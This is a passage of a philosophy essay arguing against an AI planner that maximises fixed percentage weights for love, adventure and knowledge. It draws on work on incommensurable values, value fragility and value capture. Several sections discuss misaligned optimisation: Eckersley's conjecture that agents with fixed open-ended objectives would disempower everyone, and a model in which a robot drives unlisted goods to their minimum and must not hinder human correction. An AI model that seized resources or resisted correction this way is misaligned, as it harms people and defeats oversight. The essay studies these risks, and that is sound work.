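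But the institute accepts that some futures are much better than others, so it too has to judge between them. Suppose people are free to experiment for a million years, argue about the results, and all end up choosing the same way of life, which really is the best for each of them. In his May replies, MacAskill considers a similar case and thinks that even if each person chose well, the result could be a huge loss of value, and that people who cared about variety might agree to live differently. If variety is valuable only for what it helps people discover, they don't need such an agreement once there is nothing left to learn. So people who find this uniform world as bleak as Homogeneity must value variety for some further reason, while those who find it perfectly good were probably objecting to the planner all along.

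## Whether love and adventure can share one scale

A planner who cares about variety could add it to the list and give it 10%. Some philosophers would object to the 10%, and to the 50, 30 and 20 as well. They think asking what percentage of a good universe is love is like asking what percentage of a good joke is timing. On their view, there is no right figure, so any figure the planner uses is made up.

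If they are right, better surveys and longer reflection won't help. Replacing the weighted sum with a product or a curve won't help either, because those formulas need numbers too.

### No common unit

Two goods are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures both of them. Two options are *incomparable* if neither is better and they are not equally good. (Usage varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for options of this kind, and some writers call options incomparable only if nothing positive can be said about how they compare.)

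The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, traces the word "incommensurable" to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that no ratio of whole numbers equals the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side. The diagonal is still clearly longer than the side. Goods can likewise be ranked without a common unit. In *Hard Choices*, Chang points out that no unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement each contribute to your well-being, but the achievement clearly contributes more.

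If a woman can always say exactly how much extra adventure would make up for losing an hour of love, we can build a common unit for love and adventure out of her answers. The theorem about additive formulas did something similar, but it started from a person who can rank every combination of goods. So to show that there are no percentages, a critic has to argue that for some pairs of options there is no exact answer to give, and not just that love and adventure have no common unit.

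### One more happy evening

Consider two lives. Marta marries her first love, raises three children and hardly ever leaves her valley. Olga sails alone around the world and crosses two ice caps, with friends in many ports but nobody waiting at home. Suppose that we think about these lives for a long time and neither seems better. We might conclude that they are equally good. The *small-improvement argument* is meant to show that they aren't:

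1. Neither Marta's life nor Olga's is better than the other.
2. If we add one more happy evening with her husband, Marta's life becomes slightly better than it was.
3. Marta's improved life is still not better than Olga's.
4. If the two original lives were equally good, anything better than Marta's would also be better than Olga's. Marta's improved life would then be better than Olga's, which contradicts step 3. So the original lives are not equally good.
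5. Therefore Marta's life is not better than Olga's, not worse, and not equally good.

No method that gives each life a single score can fit all three judgements. If the two scores differ, one life already ranks higher. If both are 70, an extra evening raises Marta's score to 70.01 and puts her ahead. The weighted sum, the product and the minimum all give each world a single score.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), with careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist as his example. Ronald de Sousa had published a version in 1974.

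One reply is that one of the lives is better, or they are equal, and we just can't tell. Chang answers with cases where you are the authority. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better to you than the sorbet. It is hard to say what you could be ignorant of. This is convincing for desserts, but nobody has the same authority over which of two lives is better. For cases like that, Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, describes an appointments committee that has read and argued over everything two philosophers have written, and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She thinks the committee has positive evidence for its verdict and doesn't just lack information.

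Chang also has a version that doesn't depend on any particular verdict. With enough evenings taken away, Marta's life would be clearly worse than Olga's, and with enough added, it would be clearly better. If the two lives were exactly equal at some point in between, half an evening less would make Marta's life worse than Olga's and half an evening more would make it better. A single evening would then be enough to take her life from worse to better, which is hard to believe when the two lives are so different.

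### On a par, or just vague

Chang concludes that Marta's and Olga's lives are *on a par*. She thinks this is a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equally good. There is a difference in taste between the sorbet and the pie, unlike between the sorbet and itself, but it doesn't favour either. Options are typically on a par when they are very different in kind and neither is far better than the other.

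Why not say instead that there is simply no comparison between the two lives? Chang's answer is the *chaining argument*. Suppose we make Olga's life worse in tiny steps until her only adventure is missing the last train home. Marta's life is clearly better than that one, so we can compare those two. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect can't turn lives we can compare into lives we can't. If we now undo the steps one at a time, we can still compare the lives when we get back to the original Olga. (In Chang's own example, Mozart takes Marta's place, and the steps lead from Michelangelo down to a hopeless sculptor called Talentlessi.)

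The chaining argument looks a lot like the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, so by repetition a single grain is a heap. Chang replies that "bald" and "round" apply in degrees, whereas two things either are comparable or aren't. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this defence fails and that the chaining argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable".

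John Broome thinks vagueness explains the whole phenomenon. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs won't settle which they are. "Better than" may have borderline cases too, in which it is neither true nor false that Marta's life is better. Nicolas Espinoza objects in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument doesn't distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Broome also has a more ambitious argument that vagueness rules out incomparability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle behind it, and Wlodek Rabinowicz questions that principle in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*. But the simpler version remains attractive, because everybody already accepts that words can be vague, while a fourth relation is an extra assumption.

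Chang objects that vagueness would make hard choices too easy. If it were merely vague which of two careers is better, you could settle it arbitrarily, as you can with whether to call a man bald. I don't find this decisive. It may be vague exactly when a dying patient counts as dead, but a transplant surgeon still can't settle that arbitrarily.

The ignorance view is the most favorable of these explanations to the weights proposal, since correct percentages could exist and the planner should keep looking for them. On Broome's view, "love matters more than knowledge" could be plainly true while "love is exactly 50%" is neither true nor false. On Chang's view, any single list makes the comparison more precise than it really is. If either Broome or Chang is right, a planner who writes down 50% when 45% would have done just as well has made a choice about what fills a twentieth of the universe.

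### What a friend will not sell

Raz makes a stronger claim about friendship and companionship. Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks this is partly because refusing to compare companionship with money has a symbolic meaning, and because people who don't refuse are not capable of companionship. He doesn't think companionship is worth more than any amount of money. If it were, everyone who chose money would be making a mistake, but he thinks they may have chosen another kind of life, which could be fulfilling in other ways.

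Chang objects that Raz's view seems to make incomparability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. She also objects that the view doesn't fit with incomparability working in both directions. If friendship and money were incomparable, money would be no worse than friendship, and it would be puzzling that people refuse to sell a friendship but would gladly spend money to have one. Chang thinks such people do compare the two and rank friendship far higher, at least until the sum becomes enormous. She calls this "emphatic comparability".

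Even if Raz is right, his claim applies only to people in the relationship. A village council that can fund either a community hall or a climbing wall must judge how much companionship and adventure each would bring, and no one on the council betrays a friend by doing so. The planner is in the same position, so weighing these values does not disqualify it from any role it was trying to fill.

The planner's numbers are supposed to record what humans value. But if Raz is right, the people best at friendship will refuse to say how much adventure they would take in exchange for a friend. Those who do answer will tend to be less capable of friendship, and their answers will set its weight for everyone.

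The planner also has to create friends. On Raz's view, friends must believe that friendship has no price, yet the planner used an exchange rate to decide how many friendships to make. If that rate is correct, the plan seems to require trillions of people to hold a false belief. A proponent could answer that friends need only refuse to think in terms of prices, which doesn't require them to believe anything false. Many actual friendships seem to work this way. Similarly, parents who buy life insurance have put some figure on their absence, but they don't think about it when they put their children to bed.

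### Valuing without promoting

Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) argues that we value different things in different ways. We may love one thing, respect another and merely use a third. On her account, calling something good roughly means that it makes sense to value it, and sometimes there is no point in asking which of two goods is worth more overall. She thinks it would be "foolish, boring, and stultifying" to rank every work of art. In one of her examples, the only way to save our dying mother is to give up a friendship. In ordinary moral thinking, we ask what we owe to our mother and to our friend, rather than adding up the value of each.

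Anderson holds that where comparing two goods has no practical use, it is neither true nor false that one is better. Chang replies that we sometimes do need the comparison. A planner filling the universe would need it, but only because it has decided to fill the universe by numerical weights, and Anderson could say that this decision was the mistake.

T. M. Scanlon makes a related point about friendship in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Someone who values friendship is loyal to her friends, cares how they are doing and makes time for them. If she betrayed one friend in order to make several new ones, we wouldn't say this showed how highly she valued friendship. Yet under the weighted sum, the betrayal raises L and so raises V. This is true whether the weight of love is 5% or 95%, so no adjustment to the weights can answer Scanlon's point.

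A proponent could forbid the planner to break up existing friendships. People can also promote friendship without misunderstanding it. A charity that introduces lonely people to one another, for example, is trying to increase the number of friendships in the world. But it seems wrong to treat promotion as the only right response to friendship, and the weights proposal does this because the planner's only instruction is to maximize V.

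This objection doesn't depend on incomparability, though people often confuse the two. As Chang notes, we can compare options by how well they respect a value, not just by how much of it they produce. Someone could believe that love and adventure share a precise scale and still refuse to betray a friend for a higher total. And a planner could maximise even if its scale couldn't rank some options against each other.

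### Two weightings at once

Chang's "nominal-notable" comparisons pair a trivial instance of one good with an outstanding instance of another. For example, a friendly wave from a neighbour is a small instance of affection, while the first crossing of Antarctica is a great adventure. We can say that the crossing is worth more, which we couldn't do if love and adventure were incomparable simply because they are different goods. So a weighting that gave adventure almost nothing would be wrong, even if no single weighting is right.

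A feeling of loss doesn't prove that there is a gap, either. James Griffin argues that a good can be irreplaceable without being incomparable. Someone who much prefers vanilla may take two scoops of it over one scoop of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. Many people who miss something in the 50/30/20 world could be missing it in this way.

Chang also thinks that the exchange rate between goods depends on the question we are asking. An emergency doctor could save lives for twenty hours a day. If she stops after sixteen and has a good dinner, she hasn't misjudged the value of human life, because having a balanced life of her own also matters in her choice. So the rate at which people trade love for adventure in their own lives may not be the rate the planner needs for deciding what makes a universe good.

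The mathematics can allow for the gaps. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem without the completeness axiom. If someone's preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, a *set* of utility functions represents them. That person finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set.

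Suppose the set has two members, one weighting love, adventure and knowledge at 50/30/20 and the other at 30/50/20. Here are four worlds, described by how many units of each good they contain:

| World | Love, adventure, knowledge | Score at 50/30/20 | Score at 30/50/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearth | 60, 20, 20 | 40 | 32 |
| Hearth+ | 62, 20, 20 | 41 | 32.6 |
| Voyage | 20, 60, 20 | 32 | 40 |
| Library | 20, 20, 60 | 28 | 28 |

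Hearth+ is better than Hearth because it scores higher on both weightings, and Library is worse than all the others. But Voyage is neither better nor worse than either Hearth or Hearth+, which is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. A large enough improvement would make Hearth better than Voyage. With more than 86.7 units of love, Hearth would score higher than Voyage on both weightings.

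In general, giving up one unit of adventure for more love is an improvement if it adds more than 1.67 units of love, and a loss if it adds less than 0.6. In between, the set gives no ranking. Someone planning a weekend will rarely notice this gap because it affects only a few hours, but for someone planning a universe it affects galaxies.

The theorem doesn't specify what the gap is. On Rabinowicz's analysis, two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one, so each function in the set could be a ranking that a reasonable person may hold. Broome could read the same functions as different ways of making "better" precise. Giving each world a range of scores would be simpler than using a set of functions, but it loses information. The ranges for Hearth (32 to 40) and Hearth+ (32.6 to 41) overlap, which hides the fact that Hearth+ is definitely better. Chang, in *Parity, interval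 value, and choice*, argues that representing values by intervals is incompatible with parity.

The set does imply an answer to a puzzle due to Caspar Hare. Let Voyage+ be Voyage with two more units of adventure. One ticket gives you Hearth+ if a coin lands heads and Voyage+ if it lands tails. Another gives you Voyage on heads and Hearth on tails. On both weightings, the first ticket has an expected score of 36.8 and the second has 36, so the first is better. Yet however the coin lands, the world you get from the first ticket isn't better than the one the second would have given you. Hare thinks you should take the first ticket anyway, but other philosophers disagree.

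### What the planner does with the gaps

Suppose the planner again has 100 units of resource, but this time every good takes one unit to make. All love scores 50 on the first weighting and 30 on the second, and all adventure scores 30 and 50. Any mixture of the two scores between them, and none of these worlds is better than another. So the planner may build pure love, pure adventure or anything in between. But it may not build any knowledge, even though knowledge has 20% on both lists. Each unit of knowledge adds 0.2 on either weighting, and a unit of love in its place would add at least 0.3.

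If love takes two units of resource to make, as in the earlier examples, the planner no longer has a choice. Adventure gives the most value per unit of resource on both weightings, so the planner must fill the universe with it. Admitting that there are gaps therefore makes the planner's scale more accurate but doesn't bring back the mixture.

Gaps also create a risk that a planner will make the world worse in steps. A planner that has Hearth+ may swap it for Voyage, since Voyage isn't worse. It may then swap Voyage for Hearth, for the same reason, and end up with a world definitely worse than the one it started with. Broome suggests that a person who chooses Voyage over Hearth+ is committed to choosing Voyage over anything worse than Hearth+, and can change their mind later only by disowning the earlier choice. A planner could follow a similar rule by keeping a record of what it has turned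 down.

Chang has a different account of what to do when options are on a par. The options themselves give a person no further reason to choose one over another, but she can create new reasons by committing herself to one, as Olga did when she bought the boat. If that is right, it matters who makes the commitment. When one planner commits the whole universe to a single mixture, trillions of people lose the chance to choose for themselves, even though nothing about love or adventure required the planner to choose for them.

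### Machines without a single objective

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Peter Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict sense. He starts from results in population ethics where several plausible principles together imply that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, which no complete ranking can satisfy.

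He proposes two alternatives. A system could have a partial ranking, which sometimes gives no verdict, or it could assign probabilities, such as 70% that A is better than B. The probabilities have a limit. Every ranking of A, B and C violates at least one of the three demands, so the probabilities of violating each of them must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a third or more. (The probabilities can also suit someone who thinks that a correct scale exists and we don't know it, so using them needn't involve incomparability.)

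Eckersley conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower everyone else, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. The example with two weightings is a reason to be cautious about the second conjecture, because every world the planner may choose uses all 100 units of resource. Anybody who wanted to keep a few units for something off the list would be an obstacle under both weightings. Eckersley admits that it is hard to say what a system should do when it can't rank its options. It might ask a human, search for a clearly better option or do nothing, but he considers none of these ideal.

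Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that utility functions don't account for the possibility that human values are incommensurable, and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. Such an assistant would never need a figure for what percentage of the universe should be love. The proposal leaves the question of what a good universe would contain to people, who can go on disagreeing about it.

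## Whether the list of values can be closed

Some critics think the weights proposal goes wrong by closing the list of values, because people who still disagree about what a good universe contains can also change their minds. The planner would act everywhere and permanently on human values as someone understood them on one particular day. If a city council forgets about noise when it scores housing plans, tenants complain and the council can add noise to its criteria the following year. A planner that had already turned all matter into love, adventure and knowledge would have nothing left with which to correct an omission.

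### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky gives the best-known example in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a mind with nearly everything humans value except boredom, by which he means our desire not to do the same thing over and over. This mind works out the single best experience and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time.

Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that knows which feelings humans most enjoy, but not that those feelings should be about something real. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Another mind makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them, though he doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible. He concludes that leaving out a single value would, in some cases though not all, make the future worthless.

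Yudkowsky doesn't expect a superintelligent mind to notice its mistake, because boredom isn't one of the values it judges by. Intelligence doesn't produce boredom. An agent that wants as much as possible of something has reason to explore for a while, but after that it gets the most by repeating the best option it has found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve.

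He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, but he thinks it would exist only if somebody who wanted it worked to bring it about, so he isn't recommending that we leave the future alone. Improving on human values requires a standard of improvement, and he thinks that standard exists only in human brains.

The boredom case will persuade only people who already think repeating an excellent experience adds little. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", mentions that several of his friends accept endless repetition of the best experience, or life inside an experience machine. If Yudkowsky is right, his values differ so much from theirs that their ideal future would be worth almost nothing to him.

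### What happens to a good that the formula omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about omissions that doesn't depend on anyone's view of boredom. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot maximizes a score based on only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but all of them use up a shared resource, so beyond some point, more of one means less of another.

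"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves in its first theorem that if the world eventually reaches a stable state, every attribute missing from the formula the robot maximizes ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on something in the formula, and score higher.

The lowest possible level might not be terrible, so the second theorem needs two more conditions. One is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if the attributes contribute separately to total value, each uses resources at some minimum rate, and the good done by each extra unit of resource falls toward zero as the attribute grows. The other condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, the robot eventually pushes total value below any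 level we name.

Suppose a woman cares about love and honesty, but the planner's formula includes only love. The two amounts can add up to at most 10, so each unit of honesty the planner gives up makes room for another unit of love. Honesty can fall below zero, which means active deceit. Each good is worth 1 − 2^(−amount) to her. One unit is worth 0.5, two are worth 0.75, and no amount is worth more than 1, but an amount of −5 is worth −31.

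| Love | Honesty | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 15 | −5 | −30 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,022 |

The planner helps her at first, so a short trial could be misleading. After the halfway point it harms her, while its own score keeps rising. If honesty could not fall below zero, the damage would stop at 1.00, which is worse than where she started but not catastrophic.

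Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in an example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but give the system only two of these to maximise. Overall value eventually falls below its starting point whichever two they choose.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that more love can't always make up for less honesty. If one more unit of love always made up for one less of honesty, the planner could keep replacing honesty with love and the woman would lose nothing. So someone whose real values are a plain weighted sum may have less to fear than someone who thinks each good matters less the more there is of it. The second assumption is that every good competes with the others for resources. In many marriages honesty makes love easier to sustain, so even a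 planner who wanted only love would have a reason to keep some honesty. Unlisted goods are most at risk when they don't help sustain the listed ones.

### Nearly the right values

A list that includes everything might still be slightly wrong, and Carlsmith explains why that could matter. In everyday life, two similar sets of values lead to mostly the same choices, because people worked them out from the same familiar cases. An extreme maximiser searches a far larger range of possible worlds, and somewhere in that range the two sets may give different rankings. If the rankings become completely unrelated, the best possible world according to one set is, according to the other, about as good as a random arrangement of matter.

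He borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you take. After that the lines split, and one ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, a long way apart.

Carlsmith says this argument isn't conclusive, since somebody still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. The weights are a good test case. Suppose a unit of love takes 1.7 units of resource, and a unit of adventure or knowledge takes 1. If love, adventure and knowledge are weighted 50/30/20, the weighted sum favours adventure, which yields 0.30 per unit of resource against 0.294 for love. With weights of 52/30/18, love yields 0.306 and wins. Two people whose weights differ by two percentage points would therefore fill the universe with entirely different things. But by the formula of the person with the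 50/30/20 weights, spending 100 units of resource on love would score 29.4 out of a possible 30, a loss of only 2% of the value.

A small error in defining "love" is far more dangerous than a small error in its weight, which can completely change how the universe looks yet lose little of value. A planner that counts the feeling whether or not the beloved exists may produce nothing that someone who thinks love requires a real beloved would call love.

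Carlsmith argues that if any small difference in values is fatal, then people are a danger to one another as well. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each see the other's universe as worthless. Someone who reads a moving book might change enough to ruin the future by the standards she held the day before. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks a great many people would create a much better future than one full of paperclips. But a critic who rejects the 50/30/20 list because it is bound to be slightly wrong would have to reject her own list for the same reason.

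### Goods nobody has thought of

The woman in the two-good example knows that she values honesty, but the planner doesn't know this. A list could also omit goods that nobody has discovered.

In a comic story written as an advice column for gods, humans spoil universes by deciding that all future minds must share their values. They score every proposed mind with a fixed set of concepts. If a new kind of feeling appears, those concepts can't describe it. Even if they could, it would earn no points, so minds that have it would lose out to minds that don't. The universe fills up with creatures who have pleasure, discovery, joy, love and "vellen", but never "fleem", which isn't among the values being scored.

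One reader objected that fleem poses no problem, because it already falls under human values if we would value it, and we have no reason to miss it if we wouldn't. The reader saw no evidence for the only other possibility, a standard of value that humans could never reach. Another reader pointed out that what people value can differ from what they have written down. A society that had fixed its list a few centuries ago might have chosen the seven heavenly virtues, which include chastity, diligence and humility. Later citizens who wanted to add happiness would have been unable to. This seems right, so a critic of closed lists needn't believe in values beyond human reach.

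In *The Unimagined Good*, Michael Nielsen (2026) looks for real cases. In 379, Gregory, bishop of the small town of Nyssa, preached what Nielsen describes as the first known unequivocal condemnation of slavery. Nearly everyone ignored him, and more than a thousand years passed before others took up the idea. Nielsen thinks Gregory discovered a new view of slavery, and contrasts this with the habit of treating ethics as a choice among existing views.

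His main modern example is giving a kidney to a stranger. In the late 1990s an American nurse, Joyce Roush, told a transplant surgeon that she wanted to do this. He was surprised, because every donor he had met was giving to a friend or relative. Several thousand people have since donated in this way, though some critics still think it wrong. Nielsen adds that people can also invent new kinds of evil, so not every addition to the list would be an improvement.

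These cases are better evidence for revising the entries on a list than for adding new ones. Freedom is already on Frankena's list, and Gregory discovered that it belonged to slaves too. Roush found a new way to save a life. But an entry can have the right name and still be understood too narrowly. A planner that filled the universe with freedom in 378, as most people then understood it, might have filled it with free men and their slaves.

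In *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about how to direct the effects of powerful minds, suggests that this is the normal condition of our ideas about value. He calls the idea of values "promissory" because when we use it, we in effect promise to replace our present concepts with better ones that do the same job. A precise definition is easier to analyse, but insisting on one breaks that promise. He gives friendship as an example of how much a short entry in a list of values can leave out. A friendship consists partly of noticing your friend in a crowd, and of skills and habits that work best when that friend is there. It has no single component that a planner could copy down.

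### When people adopt the percentages

The people who wrote the list can confuse it with the values, just as the planner can. C. Thi Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a holiday on which two of his relative's friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps. They also cancelled dinners to reach their daily targets on a Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps. He doubts that they ever decided walking was more important than art or friendship. Walking was just the only one of the three that they had a number for.

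Nguyen defines *value capture* as a process that begins with someone whose values are rich and subtle, or still developing. Their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, often a number, which comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted. This happens because a crisp measure has an advantage both in private reasoning and in justifying ourselves to others. For example, it is easier to prove that you took 10,000 steps than that you were a good friend.

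Using a simple measure isn't always value capture. A woman who counts her steps for a few months, then asks whether she feels better and stops if she doesn't, is still in charge of her values. But warning people that a measure is crude may not be enough to keep them in charge. The committee behind the Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries by quality of life, said plainly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Nguyen, citing the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, reports that governments became intensely interested in their positions anyway.

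Nguyen's January 2026 book *The Score* compares such measures with the points in games. In a talk the following month, according to the Tanner Humanities Center's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026), he said the difference is that people can choose to stop playing a game and ask whether it was worth the effort. Value capture is the loss of the ability to opt out of a score and ask whether it measures anything they care about.

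This matters to the weights proposal because we would normally test a list by asking people whether it matches what they value. Suppose a generation grows up with the 50/30/20 weights, and parents praise a child for a well-balanced week. If the planner asks these people whether the list is right, many will say yes because they learned what to value from it, so their agreement would be poor evidence that nothing is missing.

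Some of them might feel bored, though. In the Science Friday interview *We're All Being Played By Metrics* (2026), Nguyen mentions the philosopher Elijah Millgram's view that boredom is a sign that we have chosen values that don't suit us. Nguyen says he learned this himself when he began writing for highly ranked philosophy journals and nearly left the profession out of boredom and despair. If Millgram is right, boredom prompts us to revise our lists of values as well as to stop repeating ourselves. A planner could add "novelty, 5%" and give everybody new experiences, but still ignore people's boredom as a sign that the list needs revising.

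### Leaving room to learn

A defender of the proposal can say that the planner should be uncertain about the list and keep learning. Uncertainty by itself changes little. If the planner gives a 60% probability to the weights 50/30/20 and 40% to 30/50/20, and has to act at once, the weighted sum averages them into 42/38/20, which is another closed list.

Learning before acting helps much more. Suppose only one of two goods matters and each is equally likely to be the one. If the planner fills the universe with either now, it has an even chance of achieving nothing. If it can first find out which one matters by using 1% of its resources, it is certain to achieve 99% of what is possible. This is a strong reason to keep options open, but only until the planner expects to lose more by waiting than it would gain by learning. It then closes the list. The planner can estimate that gain only for possibilities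 it can describe. It could set aside some probability for "a good nobody has thought of", but any figure for how valuable that good might be would be a guess, and the guess would determine how long it waited.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular correction can work in their model. At fixed intervals, the person looks at the world and gives the robot a new formula covering the attributes where more resources would then do the most good. In the example, the woman would ask for more love when she had 2 units of it, and stop the planner when love and honesty were equal. They can guarantee improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks. They also say that the robot must not hinder the person from changing the formula. Without the assumption that the robot wastes nothing, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately.

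The person they describe always knows what she values and only has trouble writing it all down. A captured generation would check the world against the percentages, and nobody can ask for fleem until someone has discovered it.

Leaving most of the universe empty for now would at least keep the matter available. But if Yudkowsky is right that improvement needs a standard and that people carry it, the planner must also preserve people who can change their minds, because the empty galaxies would be no use to a population that had stopped asking what to do with them.

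### "Finding new values, 10%"

A more ingenious reply is to add the search for new values to the list, with a weight of 10% taken from the other goods. Under the product rule from earlier, a tenth of the resources would then support philosophers, artists and anyone else who might discover new values.

If the search for new values is added to the list as one more item, the list still leaves out whatever the search finds. Suppose the searchers discover a new value, fleem. The planner's score for finding new values goes up, but the formula has no term for fleem, so the other 90% of the budget goes where it went before and no galaxy gets any fleem. The planner would also have a reason to prefer discoveries that take few resources, such as minor variations on known goods. Under the weighted sum, the planner would spend either nothing or the whole budget on the search.

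The reply works only if a discovery can change the other entries and their weights. "Finding new values" is then a procedure for amending the list, and it has no natural percentage. Benson-Tilsen's example of this kind of value is parliamentary government. Someone who values it wants a parliament to decide, including on questions that nobody has yet imagined, without necessarily wanting any particular budget or law.

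A utility function would fit this value too if it gave the highest score to whatever world the parliament would eventually choose. Benson-Tilsen accepts that we could work out this ranking afterwards from the parliament's decisions, but writing it in advance might require simulating all the debates.

The procedure has to be able to change too. Benson-Tilsen notes that a parliament that can't understand a powerful new technology will lose control to whoever can. Yet if people can amend everything, they may also discard something precious. A future assembly might decide that boredom is a nuisance and remove it from everybody, after which nobody would object to replaying one best experience. Closing the list would guard against such losses, but it would also make today's omissions permanent. Which danger is worse depends largely on what people would come to value if they kept reflecting.

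### Whether reflection leads to one list

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that people who reflected on their values probably wouldn't all reach the same ones. People with very different outlooks agree today about health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will turn to what they want for its own sake, which may differ from person to person. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between them could grow as they do more. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

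Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences have most of it and what kinds of brain produce it most efficiently. People with other views would have to settle how to trade one good against another and how quickly each good's value levels off. Forethought calls these "free parameters". If there are no moral facts independent of what people think, Forethought sees no reason to expect different people to settle all these parameters the same way after reflection. If there are such facts, people might agree on them but find them too alien to care about. Many people might also refuse to take the advice of a wiser version of themselves, just as someone buying a birthday present for her partner might ignore an argument that a stranger needs the money more.

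People probably won't agree on exact weights, since that would require agreeing on many separate questions. They are more likely to agree about large omissions, since people who disagree about how much honesty matters can still agree that a list without it is worse.

Forethought is more hopeful about trade. If most people wanted an ordinary sort of utopia and a minority wanted the greatest total well-being, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Some groups could share the same society, such as one whose members are both blissful and wise. Trade works less well between groups that each want as much as possible of a very specific thing. A group could also extort resources by threatening to create what another group hates.

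Forethought also warns that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that anyone with the right values will be able to bargain. The weights proposal gives all the power to one planner with one list, so anyone who later discovered that the list was wrong would have no galaxies to trade.

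## What the bad feeling is evidence of

A defender of the weights proposal could stop answering objections and ask instead where the bad feeling comes from. Perhaps people recoil from the 50/30/20 world only because it is unfamiliar, or because they dislike seeing a percentage next to the word "love". Their recoil would then tell us something about them and nothing about that world. Philosophers call this a *debunking argument*, and here it would go as follows:

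1. People feel that the 50/30/20 world lacks something because of some cause C.
2. C would have produced the same feeling whether or not the world lacked anything.
3. A feeling that would have arisen either way is not evidence.
4. So the feeling is no evidence that the world lacks anything.

The first premise doesn't discredit the feeling by itself, because every belief has a cause. A woman believes it is raining because drops are hitting her window, and that cause makes her belief reliable. The debunker also needs the second premise, which can be partly true. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90% of people would recoil from the 50/30/20 world if it lacked something, and 60% would recoil even if it lacked nothing. Someone who starts at even odds that it lacks something and then sees one person recoil should raise her confidence to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If both figures were 90%, she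 should stay at 50%. So a debunker has to show that the two figures are close, not just that C exists.

### A child's life and a million dollars

One candidate for C is a taboo on weighing certain things at all. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock note that people asked how much money their children or acts of friendship are worth find the question offensive as well as hard. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) use *taboo trade-off* for an exchange between a sacred value and a secular one, such as a life and money, and *tragic trade-off* for an exchange between two sacred values.

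They gave 228 people one of eight versions of a story about Robert, a hospital administrator. In half the versions, Robert can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, who is five, or use the money for equipment and doctors' salaries. In the other half, he has one liver and two dying boys. He decides either quickly or after long thought, and he either saves Johnny or doesn't. These were the average outrage scores, on a scale from 1 to 7:

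| Robert's choice | Decides quickly | Decides slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or the money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny or another boy | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People thought better of Robert for taking a long time to decide when he was choosing between two boys, but worse of him when he was choosing between a boy and money. When he spent the money on Johnny, outrage still averaged 3.43 if he had taken a long time, compared with 1.51 if he had decided quickly. Johnny got his transplant in both cases, so people were reacting to Robert's willingness to weigh a child against a budget.

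They may have been right about Robert. Agonising over whether a child is worth a new scanner reveals something about a man's character, much as Raz thinks being willing to name a price for his wife's company does. But it doesn't tell us which decision is better for the hospital's patients. Similarly, recoiling from "love 50%" might be a sound reaction to whoever wrote it down but a poor guide to how good the resulting universe would be.

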